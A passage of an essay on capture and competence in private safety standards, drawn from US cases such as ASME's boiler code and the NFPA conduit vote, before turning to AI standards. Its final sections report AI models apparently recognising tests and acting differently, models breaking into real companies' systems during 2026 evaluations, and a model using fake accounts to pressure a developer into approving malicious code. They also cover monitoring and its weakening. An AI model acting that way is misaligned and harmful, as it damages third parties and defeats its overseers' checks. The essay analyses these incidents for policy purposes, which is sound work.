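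Voluntary standards can therefore be enough on their own when a firm that ignores them bears most of the harm, as with internet protocols. When outsiders bear it, these cases suggest that private rules need someone independent to check compliance and a public authority that can punish violations. The cases give much less reason for the government to write the rules itself, since both NERC and the new audit board began with standards that practitioners had written.

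These cases cannot show how often voluntary regimes fail, because they are famous for having gone badly wrong or unusually well. OSHA's list alone contains hundreds of private standards, and few have ever led to a public inquiry. Some work well, and others may fail in ways nobody has noticed. Judgments of famous cases can also change. In 2011, *Changing Business as Usual* cited aviation's delegated engineers and INPO as examples of self-policing in industries with good reason to support it.

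A fairer test would choose the firms first and then compare their records. The management researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this in 2000 for Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the chemical industry began after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. *Changing Business as Usual* cites an analysis that attributes the programme's success to peer pressure among executives. But King and Lenox found that American members had improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies outside it. At the time, members did not need outside certification, and the industry's association had not expelled anyone for breaking the rules.

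## How standards bodies are captured

Capture means that one interest bends a rule-making process to serve itself, at the expense of the people the rules should protect. A weak standard does not prove capture. The chemical companies in King and Lenox's study may have designed Responsible Care to improve their image rather than their plants, or they may have expected it to do both.

### How to tell capture from error

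In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss also ask for evidence that the industry intended the result and acted to bring it about. They distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rules, from weak capture, in which the rules still do some good but less than they should.

Honest mistakes can look like capture. An electrical code panel required ground-fault devices on wired car chargers, and makers of circuit breakers stood to profit. The Standards Council later overturned the rule. But sixteen members had voted for it, and the NFPA's cap normally allows one interest only seven seats on a panel of that size, so a mistake is more likely than capture.

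Ordinary lobbying isn't capture, because a company that argues its case openly leaves the drafters free to reject it. Relying on industry experts isn't capture either, unless the experts use their position to favour their employers. INPO, for example, borrows inspectors from the utilities because few other people know how to run a reactor. The inspectors' loyalty to those utilities creates a risk of capture.

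Three questions help to sort the cases: whose interest the rule served, how that party got its way, and whether the body's own procedure, followed honestly, would have produced the same rule. The last is usually the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen.

### The official who answered his own question

A boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. ASME's boiler code therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the market with a floating bulb that dropped with the water. In the mid-1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe. Because boiling water surges, the probe could be dry for a moment while the level was still safe, so Hydrolevel added a short delay to prevent needless shutoffs.

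According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, in early 1971. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the part of the code covering cutoffs. After Hydrolevel's win, he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer. James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer.

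Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did with all such questions, and the rules let him reply without consulting the subcommittee if he treated the reply as unofficial. He wrote that with a delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. A federal appeals court later pointed out that Hardin's reasoning was flawed, because if the installer mounts the probe high enough, the fuel stops in time despite the delay.

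This almost certainly served McDonnell & Miller's interest. In 1973 one of the company's executives recommended keeping James on because he was good at persuading code committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and credited this strategy with a market share of over 70 per cent. ASME's normal procedure would have produced a different answer, as its response to Hydrolevel's complaint showed. In June 1972 the full committee replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also said it stood by the earlier letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for scrap.

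ASME investigated internally in 1974 and cleared everyone, because it never discovered that James had helped write the original question. His role became public in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel then sued under the Sherman Act, the main US law against restraints on competition.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers. Justice Powell, dissenting, replied that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them. He also thought it unfair that the trial court had ordered ASME to pay over $7 million while McDonnell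 & Miller had settled for $725,000. The appeals court had found the $7 million excessive.

After the affair, ASME began publishing its answers so that competitors could read them. By 1980 it had found and corrected technical errors in a few of the answers. Publication evidently improved the checking, although nobody can know how many slanted answers it deterred. Powell's fear did not come true, and ASME still interprets its codes for anyone who asks.

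A captured standard can be too strict as well as too lax. Hardin's letter harmed a competitor and the customers who lost a choice, but nobody seems to have been physically injured because of it, and the boiler code went on preventing explosions.

### A vote packed with new members

Electric wires in buildings often run through protective tubes called conduit. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked the NFPA to approve a flexible plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code. The product competed with steel conduit, and Carlon could not sell it in most of the country without that approval.

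The responsible panel first rejected the plastic conduit, then approved it in December 1979. The NFPA's members still had to accept the decision at their annual meeting in May 1980, where anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. According to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, the steel conduit maker Allied Tube agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members and outvote Carlon's supporters. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. Its lawyer acknowledged to the U.S. Supreme Court that they included executives, sales agents and the wife of a sales director (oral argument transcript, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc*, 1988). The steel companies brought 230 voters in all, and the meeting rejected the plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390.

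Carlon lost its appeals within the NFPA and sued Allied. The jury found that Allied had not broken the association's rules but had "subverted" its process for reaching consensus. It awarded Carlon $3.8 million in damages, which were tripled under antitrust law. The trial judge then threw out the verdict. He considered the NFPA "akin to a legislature" because so many states adopted its code, and the Sherman Act does not cover even dishonest attempts to persuade a legislature.

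An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc. (1988)*. At the hearing, Justice Scalia suggested that packing a meeting was just clever politics, and that in Congress people would call it genius. Carlon's lawyer answered that Allied had used a loophole in the NFPA's rules to get a result the process would not otherwise have produced. He conceded that the steel companies could lawfully have argued that plastic was dangerous, or even published a joint pamphlet about it, as long as their data were correct. The government's brief similarly distinguished presenting accurate safety information from manipulating the process.

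This case counts as capture on all three questions. The steel companies benefited, they used recruited votes, and without those votes the next edition of the code would have allowed plastic conduit. But Allied may have been right about the danger. Its lawyer told the Court that both lower courts had found scientific evidence that the plastic was hazardous in a fire. The code allowed the conduit in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys. A corrupt vote can therefore produce a defensible rule, but it gives the public no reason to trust the result.

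The NFPA's *Guide for the Conduct of Participants* (1994) tells participants not to try to swing a vote by bringing people to a meeting who have no genuine interest in the association's purposes. Committee members whom a client has paid to argue on an issue must declare this and abstain. The NFPA also extended the waiting period for new voters from 30 days to 180.

These rules make it harder to pack a meeting at the last minute, but a determined industry could still do it by planning ahead. An executive of a conduit company could plausibly claim a genuine interest in fire safety. Low attendance adds to the risk. Another 56 votes on the losing side would have reversed the members' 2026 vote on fuel stations. Allied alone brought nearly three times that many voters. The threat of another lawsuit is probably a stronger safeguard than the rules.

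### The engineers who banned bidding

A profession that writes its own rules can favor its members without packing a vote. In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) added a clause to its code of ethics that barred members from competing on price. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1978 ruling on the ban, clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation and could discuss the fee only afterwards. If a client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw. About 12,000 of the society's 69,000 members were consultants who sold their services to clients.

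The government sued in 1972. NSPE replied that price competition would endanger the public, because an engineer who had bid too low would be tempted to do careless work. This argument had some merit. Engineering fees came to about 5 per cent of the cost of construction, while the engineer's decisions directly affected 50 to 80 per cent of it. On a $10 million building, hiring an engineer who charged 20 per cent less would save about $100,000, but a design that added just over 1 per cent to the remaining costs would cancel that saving.

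That is a good reason for clients not to choose on price alone, but the ban took that choice away from every client, including large companies that could judge for themselves. The Court also noted that the safety argument depended on the ban keeping fees up. It called the defence a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act and upheld an order against the ban. No court investigated whether low bids had led to unsafe buildings, because the answer would not have changed the result.

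The ban served members' financial interests. It still passes the test of honest procedure, because NSPE followed its own rules and would presumably have adopted the clause again. But clients had no vote, and following procedure is a good defence only if the people a rule harms have some say in it.

NSPE deleted the clause after the ruling, according to its *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025). The remedy freed engineers to bid but did not oblige them to, as Quinn (1980) reassured fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*. Much public work still uses the older method of choosing architects and engineers by qualifications and negotiating the fee afterwards. The Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to use this method, and many states have similar laws. The method is easier to defend in public work because elected legislators chose it for the government's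 own purchases.

### The brake on the table saw

Table saw makers spent two decades resisting a device that would have saved thousands of fingers. The evidence is mixed on whether the dispute is an example of capture, though people often cite it as one.

SawStop's table saws have an electrical sensor that detects contact with the human body. A brake then stops the blade and drops it below the table quickly enough to avoid a serious injury. In April 2003 the inventor, Stephen Gass, and others associated with SawStop asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of technology on all table saws. The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) sets out the rule the agency eventually proposed. When a probe standing in for a finger approaches the blade at one metre per second, the saw would have to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres.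 That gives the saw about 3.5 thousandths of a second to react. The proposal was a performance standard, so makers could choose how to meet it.

Since 2010 the industry's voluntary standard has instead called for a modular blade guard, a barrier that the user can take off for certain cuts. The CPSC found that injuries did not fall between 2010 and 2018, and data up to 2021 showed the same. In 2017 emergency departments treated about 26,500 people who had touched the blade, nearly all with finger injuries.

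The flat trend is weaker evidence against the guard than it seems. Old saws stay in use for years, and a special study by the agency suggested that saws with the new guards might be safer. Compliance was also incomplete. The Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade association, estimated that in 2017 the new guards came with 80 per cent of small bench saws sold, 33 per cent of larger contractor saws and 25 per cent of cabinet saws. Weighted by sales, roughly three in ten new saws still lacked the guards seven years after the standard took effect.

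The manufacturers objected to the cost of the rule. Bench saws make up about four-fifths of sales, and the cheapest sell for $129. In 2017 the CPSC's staff expected the rule could more than double the price of the cheapest models. Each time the brake fires, the owner must replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade. A hobbyist who cannot afford the safer saw might keep an old one or use a more dangerous tool.

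They also objected to SawStop's patents. A rule that every saw must stop on contact would have forced them to license the technology from a competitor or invent another method. Bosch did invent one, which dropped the blade without destroying it, but SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which banned imports of the Bosch saw in January 2017. According to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*, Gass also gave more than $40,000 to the campaigns of California legislators as part of an effort to make the technology compulsory there. The bill to require it failed.

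Both sides therefore wanted a rule that suited their business. But the CPSC estimated that its proposal would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with benefits exceeding costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. If those figures are even roughly right, the public lost a great deal when the rule failed. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, called the agency's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient.

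SawStop sued the large saw manufacturers, alleging that they had agreed in 2001 to boycott its technology and had later manipulated the voluntary standard. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the boycott claim to proceed but dismissed the claim about the standard. In 2018 the court ruled that SawStop had sued too late, so no court ever decided whether the boycott had taken place.

The manufacturers clearly gained from a standard without a brake, but a balanced committee might not have required one either, since it might have hesitated to give a single patent holder so much power. Many standards bodies handle this problem by requiring a technology only if its owner promises to license it on reasonable terms. SawStop discussed licences with large manufacturers in the early 2000s, but the talks failed. In 2024 it offered to give up one important patent if the federal rule took effect, although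 it held many others.

The federal rule never took effect. The commissioners had voted 3–1 in October 2023 to publish the revised proposal, but in 2025 the Federal Trade Commission recommended rolling it back. The National Consumers League condemned the recommendation, citing 4,000 amputations a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. That August the CPSC announced it would drop this and several other proposals. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objected to rules that raise costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition, but did not discuss the saws separately. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September, more than 22 years after the petition (Federal Register, 2025).

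### When the company being judged pays

A well-written standard can still fail if the people who apply it depend on the companies they judge. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) write criteria for judging how likely a bond is to be repaid, then grade bonds against them. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

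Moody's and S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers at different times, which let the economists John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie measure the effect in a 2012 study. In the early 1970s Moody's already charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and S&P tended to rate the same bonds more strictly. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, with the largest increase for bonds likely to bring in higher fees. This is unusually good evidence that who pays affects judgement, because both agencies were rating the same bonds in the same economy.

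The stakes grew when banks began to bundle thousands of mortgages into securities. A few banks brought the agencies most of this business, and those banks could take their next deal to another agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to an average of 30 mortgage securities every working day. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A that year were later downgraded.

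An issuer can profit from choosing which agency rates its securities, even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each have a 20 per cent chance of overrating a security by mistake, independently of one another. If the issuer asks all three and pays only for the highest rating, which is the only one investors see, that rating will be inflated 49 per cent of the time.

Honest error also contributed to the failures before 2008. The agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once, and many investors with their own money at risk believed the same. But in a 2012 study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, a type of complex security, John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that a leading agency often made adjustments that its own main model did not support. Most of these adjustments increased the share of a security rated triple-A. The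 fact that issuers paid the agencies very likely made the ratings worse, though it probably was not the only cause of the disaster.

Congress increased the credit rating agencies' legal liability in 2010 and created a new office to inspect them, but issuers still pay for their own ratings. The finance researchers Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang found that corporate bond ratings after the reform were lower but not more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, apparently to protect themselves. Congress had also considered having a public board assign an agency to each new security, which would have stopped issuers from choosing who rated them, but regulators never set one up.

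A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such a board might have worked. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central fund, and have other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it did not isolate the effect of payment. The AI standards body that Hassabis proposed would also depend on money from the companies it judged, so its designers would need to settle who chooses the testers as well as who pays them.

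### What Responsible Care achieved

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they may not be typical. Studies of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, avoid that problem by comparing hundreds of firms inside and outside it. The industry's American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required all its members to take part. The programme's codes of practice covered subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and communication with neighbours, and members reported their own progress.

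King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by how harmful it is and compared each factory's releases with those expected for its size and industry. Their sample covered about 3,600 factories owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They suggested that members had improved more slowly than other firms because they could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, and nobody punished them for it.

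Firms that joined may have differed from the others in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods designed to separate the effect of membership from such differences. They reached a similar conclusion about pollution, but their second study that year found that the programme greatly reduced accidents.

| Study | Years | Outcome | Result for members |
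|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | Toxic releases, relative to size and industry | Slower improvement than non-members |
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, on pollution | 1988–2001 | Toxic air pollution | About 16 per cent higher than at comparable factories |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, on accidents | 1996–2010 | Industrial accidents | About two-thirds fewer |

Self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while much of the harm from air pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, the programme helped firms do what was already profitable but did little to reduce harm to outsiders.

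The association tightened the rules in the mid-2000s by requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The pollution studies end before this change. The accident study includes the first few years after it, but its overall result does not isolate the effect of certification. To certify a management system, an auditor checks that a company has procedures for controlling pollution, not that its pollution has fallen.

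On this evidence, Responsible Care was weak on pollution, but this weakness does not establish capture. The industry wrote the codes and benefited from the publicity, but the studies cannot show whether it intended the programme to be weak. A balanced committee might also have written good codes and failed to enforce them.

### Public agencies are captured too

Defenders of private standards reply that government agencies have the same problem. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air fares and routes, did not allow any new airline to join the major national carriers from 1938 to 1978. Flights within California and Texas, which it did not control, often cost about half as much as regulated flights of similar length. Congress ended the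 board's control over routes and fares after 1978.

Safety regulators can be captured too. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil companies and policed their safety. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that about a third of the staff in one of the agency's royalty programmes had accepted gifts from oil companies. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the government split the agency so that rig inspectors no longer worked for the office that collected royalties.

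If the end of the table saw rule was a failure, it was a different kind. President Trump removed three of the CPSC's commissioners in May 2025, a few months before the agency withdrew the rule. A federal appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026). The new leadership opposed many rules, on products as different as off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters. The withdrawal therefore looks more like political control than capture by saw makers, though the saw makers got the result they wanted.

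Moving standards into government therefore does not remove the risk of capture, but it makes the reasoning easier to examine. The CPSC had to publish its injury estimates, its cost estimates and its decision to withdraw. ASME's investigators, by contrast, missed the central fact about their own subcommittee, and a Senate hearing revealed it.

Antitrust law also protects the public unevenly. Hydrolevel and Carlon sued because a standard shut out their products and cost them sales. When a standard is too lax, every firm in the industry may save money, and no competitor has a reason to complain. The people the standard harms may never learn that a committee considered a stricter rule.

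## Whether AI developers know enough to write safety standards

A committee free of capture can still write a bad standard if nobody on it understands the hazard. Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else, but that isn't enough to write a good standard. Drafters also have to know which precautions work, or learn from failures quickly enough to correct the ones that don't.

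### Why a wire is easier to rate than a model

The delegates who met in New York in 1896 disagreed about how warm a copper wire could safely get, but they could measure how much a given current would heat it. Heat rises with the square of the current, so doubling the current produces about four times the heat. Copper of the same gauge behaves much the same in a mill as in a house. Once engineers had agreed on a limit, an electrician could look it up in a table.

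Nobody can draw up such a table for a language model, because no formula turns its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into a list of what it will do. Researchers who study the inside of models can tell what many individual parts respond to, but they cannot yet predict a model's behaviour from those parts. Developers can run the model on any input and see the result, but there are far too many inputs to try them all. A prompt of only 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any set of tests, and a small change of wording can change the answer.

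A model's behaviour also depends on context. The same model might help a student with an essay and run commands on a company's servers, with different instructions and tools each time. Engineers can adjust a wire's rating for a hot attic because they know how heat affects insulation, but there is no comparable rule for how a model's behaviour changes between a chat window and a server.

### What a passed test is worth

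Developers therefore rely on tests, which cannot rule out rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 similar cases. For a chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of questions a day, one failure in 1,000 would mean hundreds of thousands of failures a day.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, behaved differently in tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without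 anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial.

Suppose a committee thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misuse its access to a computer network, and that a safe model always passes a safety test. If an unsafe model would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass cuts the committee's estimate to about 2 per cent. If an unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass cuts the estimate only to about 18 per cent. A failure is informative in both cases, so tests are better at ruling out unsafe models than at certifying safe ones.

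Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. A standards committee would need to know which explanation is correct, because the training would be worth including in a standard only if it caused the improvement.

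Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring exhaust on the open road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use, often with a second model that reviews the first one's actions and written reasoning. Developers need this because they cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. A standard that required monitoring would still help, but its drafters could not assume that a method that works on this year's models would work on next year's.

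### How safety engineers see the problem

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants rely more on knowing how the system works than on testing it. They sometimes require a dangerous failure to happen less than once in a billion hours of operation, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or more than 300,000 years, without a failure. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide the engineers' usual process into eight steps and ask how far each could apply to AI. The table adapts their account, using an aircraft's autopilot for comparison.

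| Step | Autopilot | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | Aircraft, weather, sensors and how often they fail | Almost any product or workplace |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the altitude within a set range | Depends on the application |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | Different in each application |
| 4. Set safety requirements | A failure so rare that no aircraft of the type should ever suffer it | No agreed limit |
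| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Repeated as the design changes | Hard without steps 1 to 4 |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Engineers write the design | Training produces the behaviour |
| 7. Verify that the system matches | Code reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests from the outside |
| 8. Make the overall argument for safety | Supports the decision to fly | Inherits every gap above |

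The first five steps are difficult because a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and steps 6 and 7 are difficult because of machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to fall back on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and that these methods give "very low confidence".

They also report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the seventh step. Investigators have traced the accidents to the fifth step, where engineers correctly built to requirements that had missed a hazard. The requirements for the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not deal properly with the failure of a single sensor. This record is discouraging for AI because developers cannot yet do verification, and the fifth step is even harder for a product with no fixed use than it is for an aircraft.

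Developers have begun to supply part of what is missing by publishing "model specs", documents that describe how their models should behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance for writing them and lists eight open problems. A model spec states requirements but does not explain how the model meets them, so it helps more with the second step than with the sixth.

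Bloomfield and Rushby call themselves outsiders to AI, and they do not think the problem is hopeless. They recommend surrounding a poorly understood component with a "guard", a simpler component that engineers can verify. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system needs only a few measurements of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity, and operators do not have to track every detail of the core. They compare relying on further training of the model itself to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

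A guard works when checking an action is easier than performing it. For example, a firewall can block every connection from a test computer to the internet, however capable the model running on it is. But no simple device can tell whether an answer about chemistry will help a student or a poisoner, so developers often use another AI model to judge this, and that model is as hard to verify as the first.

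### What safety cases can and cannot supply

Several developers hope to bring these methods together in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for companies to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

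*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by specialists in safety engineering and law, finds that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Traditional safety cases start with the design and continue until the system goes out of service. Many AI safety cases mainly explain why tests of a finished model found nothing alarming. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only further evidence of that.

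AI researchers have not agreed on which hazards a safety case should cover. One influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Under that definition, a model that pursues the wrong goal might not count as a hazard until it caused harm on that scale. Engineering knowledge also cannot settle how much risk to accept.

Safety cases also depend on existing standards, which in other industries supply many of their detailed requirements. Frontier AI has few such standards, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this as one of the biggest obstacles. A committee cannot simply require safety cases and leave the content to developers, because developers would need the committee's standards to write part of it. Safety cases could still be useful before the standards exist, since they require a developer to write down its assumptions, which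 critics can then challenge.

### What fifty standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people, including people who write standards in formal bodies, people in competing industry groups, and people in government and business who use the standards. They chose a varied group partly because committee members have an interest in more work for their committees. One interviewee said that to some of them, everything looks like a nail for ISO to hammer. Most interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer, but they described four problems.

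Companies have weak incentives to adopt the standards. A few have begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, but they also face a confusing number of similar documents from industry groups and government institutes. Certification could encourage adoption, but a certificate may lose its value when the developer updates the model, so some interviewees preferred certifying organisations rather than models. Customers can normally press their suppliers to meet a standard, as large retailers do, but AI developers' customers are spread across so many industries that few have that power.

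Committees are also poorly equipped to settle disputes about values. They are used to questions that measurement can answer, such as whether a device is safe to touch. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. If half of the male applicants get an interview, at least 40 per cent of the women should. One interviewee said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. One ISO/IEC report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy, which avoids the problem but leaves out much of what people mean by fairness.

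Participation is uneven. The main international committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, but small firms, civil society groups and poorer countries struggle to keep up. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the procedures. Some interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees at once. This multiplies their influence, because each country has one vote at ISO.

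The fourth problem is that the technology is complex and changes quickly. Researchers have well-tested ways to reduce bias in a system that sorts applicants into two groups, but far fewer for a model that writes free text on any subject. Wider participation can slow the process further, because newcomers sometimes reopen questions the committee had nearly settled. ISO and the IEC have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even these too slow for AI, and they involve less scrutiny, which makes capture easier.

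Roberts and Ziosi consider three responses. New organisations could replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for the internet, but companies have less reason to cooperate on safety standards. The formal bodies could speed up, but they might lose the careful consensus that gives their work its authority. Roberts and Ziosi prefer the third response, a division of labour. Formal bodies would standardise "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general management practices. Faster partners, such as industry groups and government AI institutes, would write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" matters, such as new testing methods.

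AISI has taken on something close to that second role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help developers establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says AISI is not trying to impose requirements. The paper acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several existing methods of managing risk.

The division of labour makes sense, but most of the worst potential harms from frontier AI are leading-edge matters, so they would go to the bodies with the weakest procedures for balance. The body that frontier developers are planning would face the same difficulty. The study also concerns bias, which researchers had examined for years before language models became common. If formal committees struggle with bias, they will probably struggle more with loss of control over AI agents, although people may disagree less about whether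 loss of control is bad.

### Whether anyone learns from failures

Good feedback could make up for some of this ignorance. The Harvard anaesthetists could not prove that their monitoring rules would work, but they knew from insurance claims how patients had been injured. Drafters of AI standards can learn in the same way only if people notice failures, find out why they happened and share what they learned. AI developers had mixed success at this in a series of incidents in 2026.

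On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that, during an evaluation, its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). On 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In one case a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded. The UK institute reported an incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Meta disclosed one the next day.

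An intrusion by an AI model can be harder to notice than a boiler explosion. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic first reported dated from April, more than three months before it became public. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Nobody had checked Anthropic's own files, which contained the evidence.

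Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, so the result depends partly on how well a model can recognise misconduct by similar models. Anthropic published the fourth case and the results of the wider search on 9 September, more than seven months after the incident. The discovery is a good argument for outside review even when the company is cooperative, because staff made it while preparing records for an outsider.

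Some of the causes were simple. The same evaluation partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that an error by Meta's testing partner also gave Meta's model unintended internet access. Drafters don't need to understand the model to write a rule requiring a check, before each test starts, that a test meant to be sealed off from the internet actually is.

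But a model with an open connection does not have to use it to break into a company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models. These labels describe what the models did but do not identify a cause that a developer could remove, the way boiler makers removed the lap seam. The instructions also make the behaviour harder to interpret, since a model that believed the targets were simulated might have acted differently had it known they were real.

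The UK institute's case is harder to blame on a configuration error. XenoSpectrum reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. A rule about sealed tests would not have prevented this, because the institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access to match what a real attacker would have.

The companies and AISI published what they found, and OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. The nuclear industry did much worse before Three Mile Island, when the lesson of a stuck valve in Ohio never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes so that others can use them.

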